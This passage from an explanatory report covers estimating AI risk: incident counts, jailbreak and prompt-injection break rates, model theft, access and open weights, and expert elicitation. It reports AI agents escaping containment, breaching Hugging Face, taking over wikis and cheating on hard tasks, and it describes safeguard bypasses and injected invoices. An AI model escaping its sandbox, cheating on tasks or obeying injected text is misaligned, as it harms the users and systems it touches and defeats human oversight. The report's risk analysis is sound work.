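Even the counts are hard to interpret, because a database can list the same failure twice and include events that aren't failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Its entries *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) both cover the same breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A third,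 *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), covers a company reorganisation that might make future harm more likely.

Companies also choose much of what becomes public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, so we can't conclude from these counts that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

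OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how much the count depends on these choices. In July its agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI treated this as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported that OpenAI's review of the breach found further escapes.

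In September, outside researchers published another case, which OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers also found traces of the agents elsewhere, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

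A chart of incidents by publication date would put the chemistry edits in September, two to four months after the agents made them. A chart by date of occurrence would put them between May and July. Neither chart would show the trend reliably, since the most recent cases may not be known yet.

Legal reporting duties may eventually make the record of incidents more complete, but they will help outside analysts only if regulators publish the reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

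An analyst must also decide what caused an incident before using it in an estimate. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers attributed their agents' escapes largely to small operational mistakes that left internet access open, and to very difficult tasks that led the agents to cheat. If that is right, the relevant exposure is the number of very hard tasks that agents attempted with internet access, rather than all tasks. The same agents might be much less likely to escape while processing routine invoices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what to include in incident reports and which records developers should keep for investigators, which would make such causes easier to establish.

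Because of these problems, a rising count need not mean a rising rate. The number of published incidents is the number of tasks, times the rate of incidents per task, times the share of incidents that become public. Suppose these are the figures for two months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 400 |
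| Share that becomes public | 10% | 25% |
| Published incidents | 20 | 100 |

The published count of incidents rises fivefold, even though the agents cause half as many incidents per task. The total number of incidents still doubles, so the public is worse off.

OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and cases rose roughly fivefold over the six months. They increased faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so growing public interest probably does not explain the whole rise. But the comparison does not correct for growth in the number of agents or the length of their tasks, so the rate per task could have risen or fallen.

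Analysts can sometimes compare two independent searches to estimate the total number of incidents, including those neither search found. If a company finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 15, and five appear on both lists, the researchers have found a quarter of the company's incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 60. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous incidents. To turn the total into a rate, analysts also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, and usually only the developer has that figure.

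## Vulnerability to attack

Because attackers search for a system's weak points, attacks need their own terms in the estimate.

| Attack | What testers measure | Where it enters the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets round the safeguards (a *jailbreak*) | Share of attempts that succeed, or what a reliable success costs | Chance that a malicious user gets the system's help |
| An outsider hijacks the system through content it reads (*prompt injection*) | Share of hostile documents or messages that change what the system does | Chance that an innocent user's system starts the harmful act |
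| Someone steals the model or alters it | Nothing directly; security audits and practice break-ins give some evidence | Chance that the safeguards no longer apply, or that the model has a hidden harmful behaviour |

Developers already test for some of these attacks separately, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does for jailbreaks and prompt injection. If a company's own accountants are the only users of its invoice agent, jailbreaks pose little risk, but invoices from outsiders could still contain prompt injections.

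### The chance of a break in one attempt

The testing company Gray Swan publishes results for dozens of models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% "chance of a break within one attempt" for chemical misuse. The attacks seek help with chemical weapons, through single messages and longer conversations. A break means that the safeguards failed, not that the help would have worked or that anyone could have carried out the rest of a chemical attack.

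If attempts are independent, the formula for yearly risk also gives the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts. For a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. The table shows the result of this calculation for three models that Gray Swan tested in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
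|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

With one attempt, Gemini 4 Neon's chemical rate is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but with 50 attempts it is less than twice as high. A low rate per attempt protects well against people who try once or twice, but much less against people who keep trying.

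### Why real attempts are not independent

The 50-attempt figures are only illustrations, because one attempt affects the next and attackers differ in skill. In each of the three invented situations below, the first attempt has a 1.4% chance of causing a break.

| Situation | Chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a break within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt by every attacker has the same chance | 51% |
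| One attacker in ten succeeds 14% of the time, and the others never do | 10% |
| All attackers learn as they go, adding 0.1 percentage points to their chance with each attempt | 86% |

Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that skill matters a great deal. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successful attempts each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, so these totals don't show how much of the difference is due to skill and how much to persistence. The 2.8% is also not comparable with the 1.4%, because the competitions count every message from a user as an attempt.

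An average failure rate can also hide a weak spot. Suppose a model's safeguards always fail on one dangerous request in 100 and fail 0.4% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is about 1.4%. But if the weak request concerns the step that holds attackers back, the estimate should use a rate close to 100%. An analyst should therefore ask for the highest failure rate for any type of request or attack, as well as the average.

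Attackers also share what they find. Once someone publishes a reliable method, anyone who copies it may have a close to 100% chance of success until the developer fixes the problem. The yearly risk then depends on how soon someone finds such a method, how long it keeps working and how many people can try it.

However, attempts leave evidence that the developer can use to detect them. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per request has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once before losing access, though many attackers can open another account.

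When an attacker is persistent, the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards is often a more useful measure than the success rate of attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, measured this cost for four models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. That price will deter almost nobody who is seriously planning an attack, so such a person's chance of breaking either of the first two models is close to 100%. For the other two, the test gives only a lower bound on the cost.

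Total risk and uplift can differ here. Breaking a better-protected model adds little uplift if an attacker can get equally good help from one that costs $300 to break, but it may add a lot if the better-protected model is much more capable.

### Which safeguards were on

A break rate applies only to the safeguards that were running during the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several configurations of the same model. An early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate biology filters were off, but every version refused them when all the production safeguards were on. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set even without the filters.

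Tests of the production system alone would have shown no change, but the early version relied almost entirely on its filters. Suppose the filters miss 1% of dangerous requests. If the model itself refuses only 10% of those, 0.9% of all dangerous requests succeed. If it refuses 99%, 0.01% succeed. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a trick that gets past the filters is no more likely than any other to work on the model.

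Developers can also lower a break rate by refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose filters block more harmless and low-risk computer security work than those of its earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The index suits someone choosing a product, but one of its parts, a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks, is more useful for a risk estimate, because a model's overall score could rise just because it became more helpful.

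The industry consortium MLCommons compares a model's safety under normal conditions with its safety under attack, and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". An analyst needs both rates as well as the gap. A rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 5% gives the same gap as a rise from 40% to 44%, but the first makes an unsafe answer five times as likely.

### Hijacking through what the system reads

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without using the system, by putting instructions in something it will read, such as a web page or an invoice. The system may then follow them as if they came from its user. Testers measure how often these attacks succeed. To turn that rate into a probability of harm, an analyst also needs to know how many hostile documents the system reads in a year and what it has permission to do.

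This rate helps explain the 10% chance per year, assumed in the fault tree, that a forged invoice of more than €1 million fools the invoice agent. If each hostile invoice has a 0.1% chance of working, about 105 of them a year across all customers would produce that 10%. If fraudsters sent ten times as many, the probability would rise to 65% with no change in the agent, and a developer that measures only the rate per document would not notice the increase.

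As with jailbreaks, the attempts are not independent, since all 100 customers use copies of the same agent. However, the agent's permissions limit the damage, and jailbreaks have no close parallel to this. An agent that can draft payments but can't release them may be easy to hijack and still do little harm.

### Theft and tampering

An attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account bans or monitoring, and can train away most of its remaining refusals. The attacker's chance of breaking the safeguards becomes practically 100%, and nobody can count or limit the attempts.

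The best-protected models may face more risk from theft than from jailbreaks. Suppose a state-backed group has a 1% chance per year of bypassing a model's safeguards and a 3% chance of stealing the model. If these are independent, its yearly chance of gaining unrestricted access is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4%. Halving the chance of a jailbreak lowers the total to 3.5%, and halving the chance of theft lowers it to 2.5%. Theft is irrelevant when anyone can download the model, and a hobbyist's chance of stealing a protected one is close to zero.

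The 3% is very hard to estimate. A record without thefts is weak evidence because it covers so few years. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but the equation behind it shows that five years without a theft are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 45%, and even that assumes the developer would have noticed a theft. Practice break-ins show whether one team could get in with the time it had, and the rest of the estimate depends on judgement.

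Judgements about theft can also go out of date quickly. The Astra models' success against AISI's simulated research company is a good reason to redo any estimate that assumes only a large team of human experts could steal a model, although this result doesn't give a probability of theft.

Someone with access to the weights could also alter them, with much the same effect as poisoning the training data. An assessor can check who can change the model and whether the version in use is identical to the one that passed the tests.

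### Severity scores

Security teams find more software flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank them. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do to the affected system. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar score, since developers will never eliminate them entirely and must decide which to deal with first.

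Several organisations have proposed ways to grade jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak partly by how many models and companies it affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to a new purpose. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on the capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use.

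Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed draft covering jailbreaks that get an AI system to help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak on four scales, and the total determines its level, from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Scale | Question | Term it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Rise in an attacker's chance of success |
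| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets does it work on? | How many steps of a scenario it helps with |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to use? | Share of attackers able to use it |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find or obtain it? | How soon attackers have it |

No fixed rule could convert the total into a probability, because it leaves out how many people want to attack, how often they try and how good their targets' defences are. The total also combines factors that an estimate has to keep separate, so an analyst will usually learn more from the four individual scores. For example, a jailbreak that gives expert-level help but is known only to one trusted researcher could get a similar total to a much weaker one on a public forum, although attackers are far more likely to use the weaker one this year.

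In software security, a separate tool called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It relies on security companies' long records of which flaws attackers went on to exploit, and no comparable record exists for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's score also measures uplift, so it can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have scored highly because no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. A low score does not mean the total risk is low.

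Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. This caution makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond, but it would bias an estimate that treated the level as a best guess.

Developers often score their own systems. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings itself, but an analyst should still check who gave a score before relying on it.

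### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. A fuller company report followed on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives its account of the attack:

1. In June, the attackers infected an engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.
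2. In September, they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer.
3. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. The first five took less than four minutes.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The size of the harm therefore depends on whether we count all $6.3 billion stolen or only the roughly $3.5 billion still missing.

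The case also shows that a persistent attacker can succeed even when the defender stops most attempts. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. If each of those threats was one attempt, the attackers succeeded once in 58 attempts, or 1.7% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, because what the attackers learned in June helped them choose their next target.

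Most of the steps were ordinary security failures, and the AI tool mattered only because of them. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 5% chance per year of taking over a suitable engineer's computer. From there, they have a 10% chance of reaching the wallets without an AI tool and a 30% chance with one. The yearly probability of a theft is then 0.5% without the tool and 1.5% with it. Halving the chance that attackers take over a computer would lower the 1.5% to 0.75%, while cutting off the tool's access to sensitive systems would lower it to 0.5%.

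Constantin does not report how the attackers got the AI tool to do what they wanted. They may have tricked it, in which case its resistance to prompt injection belongs in the estimate. Or they may have given it commands from the engineer's computer, and it carried them out as designed. In that case, a prompt injection test would have shown no problem, and the relevant measure was how much the tool could do for anyone using that computer.

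## Ease of access and scale of use

A break rate is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how many people can reach the system, how much each attempt costs, and how much skill it takes. For accidents, access determines how many people rely on the system and could be harmed by its mistakes.

An estimate needs more detail about access than whether a model is "open" or "closed". A free model that needs a room full of servers may be harder for most people to use than a paid chatbot. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides access into resourcing (such as having the computers to run a model), technical usability and utility. It compares two models that anyone can download with two that only their developers host, and finds that similar considerations apply to all four.

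| What to record | Term it changes | Where to get the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open or closed weights | Whether safeguards and monitoring stay on, and how long the system remains available | Release terms |
| Price | Attempts that each attacker can afford | Cost of a full test run |
| Skill needed | Share of malicious people who can use the system | Trials with people of different skill |
| Identity checks | Share of malicious applicants who get in | Test applications and records of past abuse |
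| Number of users | People exposed to accidents, and how many malicious users there are | Counts of active users |
| Tools and permissions | Harm that one mistake or one attack can do | Default settings, and how many customers change them |

The last row is easy to get wrong because customers often change the defaults. Suppose each of the invoice agent's 100 customers has a 0.2% chance per year that the agent proposes a wrong payment of more than €1 million, and the person who approves payments stops 90% of these. The expected number that go through is 0.02 a year. If five customers switch off the approval step, it rises to 0.029, and those five account for about a third of the total. The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter accordingly asks companies to consider the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee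 these.

### When more users outweigh better safeguards

In this invented example, a developer can offer a model to vetted users without safeguards or to everyone with strong ones.

| | Vetted users, no safeguards | Everyone, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 20,000 | 10 million |
| Share who intend serious harm | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Malicious users | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds in a year | 20% | 0.1% |
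| Chance of at least one success | 20% | 63% |

The safeguards make each malicious user 200 times less likely to succeed, yet the general release is about three times as likely to lead to harm. To reduce its risk to 20%, the developer would have to cut each malicious user's chance of success to about 0.022%. This calculation is based on malicious users succeeding or failing independently, so it excludes the possibility that one publishes a way around the safeguards and the other 999 copy it.

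Accidents need no malicious users at all, and their expected number rises in proportion to use.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made both a restricted and a public release in 2026. On 7 April, it offered Claude Mythos Preview to 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It held the model back from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access later widened to several hundred organisations. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

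| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 50 organisations, later several hundred | The general public |
| Price per million tokens (word fragments) | $25 read, $125 written | $10 read, $50 written |
| Main protection against misuse | Choice of users | Filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model |

The general release also made each attempt cheaper, since $10,000 buys 80 million output tokens from Mythos Preview or 200 million from Fable 5. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That probably means people who had access to it, but an assessor needs the number who used it, which would be lower.

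Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models, so a difference in risk could come from their abilities. Mythos 5 allows a cleaner comparison with Fable 5 because it is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic launched both on the same day but at first gave Mythos 5 only to the Glasswing partners.

Restricting access does not keep out every unapproved user. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. An estimate for a restricted release therefore needs a separate term for unauthorised users.

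Identity checks can also be too crude to exclude only the intended users. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access with different checks. An assessor would have to estimate the number of users and the break rate separately for each tier.

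### Why open weights change the estimate

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed, and that if it does, the chance of a disaster is 2% for each month the model is available. If the developer hosts the model, notices the problem after three months and withdraws it, the total risk is about 0.6%. If the developer had published the weights, the risk over five years would be about 7%. The second figure assumes that defences don't improve. If they do, the monthly risk should fall from year to year.

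Publishing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards, as theft does, but for everyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of two leading open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot benchmark on terrorism in which "abliterated" models, open models altered to stop them refusing, had almost no guardrails.

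Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. One professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. An assessor who multiplies the number of ordinary users by the chance that each will remove the safeguards will therefore get far too low a figure. It is better to estimate how soon anyone will remove them and share the result. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power to run and retrain that their risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

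One recommendation for estimating the capability term is to test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after further training, as well as what it can do as released. Release also changes the risk of accidents, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training and the developer's fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. The developer can't observe how people use the copies, so the estimate of exposure is also a guess.

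A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with Concordia AI, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. This order gives testers time to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still act on it. Once the weights are published, the risk is the same as for any other open release.

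### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models soon match the best closed ones, restricting a closed model mostly delays the risk. AISI found that leading open models had the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking gap at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

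The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking but one from December 2025 overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune open models to the public tests. If so, the private figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do.

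For a hacking scenario, six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but an assessor should not simply add six months to a closed model's release date. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, so the price per run exaggerates its advantage. But Opus 4.5 still cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's model on tasks that both always solved.

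### Why an access estimate expires

The price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling, but estimates of how fast differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that they fall 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a second. Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts. Suppose an attempted attack now costs $1,000 in computing and has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 can make 10 attempts, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. If the cost falls tenfold in a year, the same budget will then buy 100 attempts and raise that chance to about 63%.

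| | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $10,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| After one year | $100 | 100 | 63% |
| After two years | $10 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

In this example, the model's skill at the attack and the attacker's budget stay the same. The calculation applies only if the attempts are independent and computing is the main cost. An attack that also needs a laboratory or a team of people won't get ten times cheaper in a year.

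The result depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. The attacker's chance after one year would be about 28% if the cost fell 3.23-fold a year, and about 91% if it fell 24.5-fold. An assessor should therefore try a slow and a fast rate as well as a middle one.

The price of a hosted model eventually stops limiting misuse, because people can run a similarly capable open model on their own hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An estimate that relies on price or identity checks should therefore state a date after which it no longer holds. The EU's Code lets companies use changes in user access, computing power or a model's tools as triggers for new tests, which would catch some relevant changes before that date.

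### The dispute over marginal risk

Developers often call uplift *marginal risk*, and they disagree with their critics about what to measure it against. One side counts only what a model adds to the tools and information people already have. As Tse and colleagues put the argument, an open model adds very little risk if it merely repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because a tester can compare two models without knowing how often disasters happen.

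The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence for this side. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. If so, attackers could still get everything the bypass had offered from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. However, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, which covers only one bypass and not everything an attacker might get from the model.

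The other side objects that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep rising, as in the earlier example of ten releases that each added 10%. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives the example of OpenAI, which released its open model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently state whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

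The critics' best evidence comes from the companies' own policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed the companies to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the competitor and to announce any such change. Even so, one careless company could cause several others to lower their standards at once. It is also hard for a company to tell how capable a competitor's model is and what safeguards it has.

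Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time without AI and 4% of the time with any one of five equally capable models. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers switch to another, so each developer can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to the success rate. But if all five withdraw their models, the rate falls to 1%, so the individual reports miss the three-percentage-point increase that the models cause together.

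Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to release one model needs to know what would happen if it didn't, while a government writing rules for all five needs to compare against a world with none of them. The company's comparison also works only if the alternatives will stay available. That is reasonable to assume for an open model, but a competitor's hosted model may later be withdrawn or get better safeguards. The comparison fails for accidents, because if another million people take bad medical advice from a chatbot, total harm rises however many competitors give the same advice.

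Neither side can settle the matter with data on actual harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear. An assessor can at least report the uplift against both baselines, along with the total.

### Access for defenders

Wider access also helps people who protect systems, so an estimate of harm that counts only attackers will be too high. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders such as hospitals and banks can also run open models on their own computers, which lets them keep private data in-house in a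 way that hosted models do not.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but several maintainers said they were overloaded and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixes can also help attackers if they become public before they reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

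An estimate should account for the benefit to defenders by lowering the attackers' success rate. Suppose wider access doubles the number of attacks from 200 to 400 a year, and the success rate, which starts at 1%, falls in proportion to the share of flaws that defenders fix. Successful attacks then rise from 2 to 3.4 a year if defenders fix 14% of the flaws, but fall to 1.6 if they fix 60%. In this example, wider access reduces harm only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws, which is a reason to give them the model first.

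## Asking experts and forecasting models for missing numbers

Even when a system is well tested, some terms in the estimate remain unmeasured, such as the 3% yearly chance that a state-backed group steals a model. Analysts fill these gaps through *expert elicitation*, a structured way to get probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Jackson and colleagues attribute the growing use of elicitation partly to the weakness of current tests. They warn that relying on it too heavily means handling uncertainty through personal judgement, and that experts struggle to give informed answers without data to start from.

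The standard procedure is the *Delphi method*, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

### From a question to a number

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another between two rounds of private estimates. For the theft of a model, it could work like this:

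1. The analyst chooses perhaps five to ten experts who between them know computer security, the likely attackers and how AI companies operate. People with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.
2. The analyst defines the event: "An outside group obtains a complete copy of this model's weights during 2027, given the security measures in the briefing."
3. The analyst supplies base rates, such as how often similar groups have broken into comparable companies. The briefing should leave out other people's estimates of the answer, because experts tend to stay close to a figure they have seen.
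4. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. They also write down their reasons.
5. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences. The aim is to find misread questions and missing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.
6. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
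7. The analyst combines them.

Letting experts choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence, but the analyst then can't compare their ranges directly. Suppose one expert's best guess is 4%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 2% and 8%. A simple way to convert this to a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 1% to 10%. With other numbers, this method can produce a probability below zero. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoided this problem by fitting each answer with a curve that can't go outside the possible values.

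### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine estimates is to give every expert the same weight, but the analyst must still choose between the mean and the median. If five experts put the chance of theft at 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 22%, the mean is 6% and the median is 2%. The mean is right if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because it accounts for the one-in-five chance that the expert who said 22% is right. The median is more reliable if the 22% may come from a misunderstanding.

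The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below these values 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. The analyst then counts how many true answers fell into each of the four ranges that the values define.

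| Position of the true answer | Expected in 10 questions | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst compares the share of answers in each band, s, with the expected share, p, and adds up the results for the four bands:

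D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions. D is about 0.9 for expert A and 15 for expert B. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts these into the scores above. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A gets about 230 times as much weight. Narrow ranges therefore help mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

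Weighting experts equally is better when there are too few test questions to distinguish skill from luck, or when the questions test a different skill from the one the estimate needs. Both problems are common with AI, since few questions about AI harm have known answers. Weighting them by performance can also let one expert determine nearly the whole result, which is hard to justify if the experts know about different parts of the problem.

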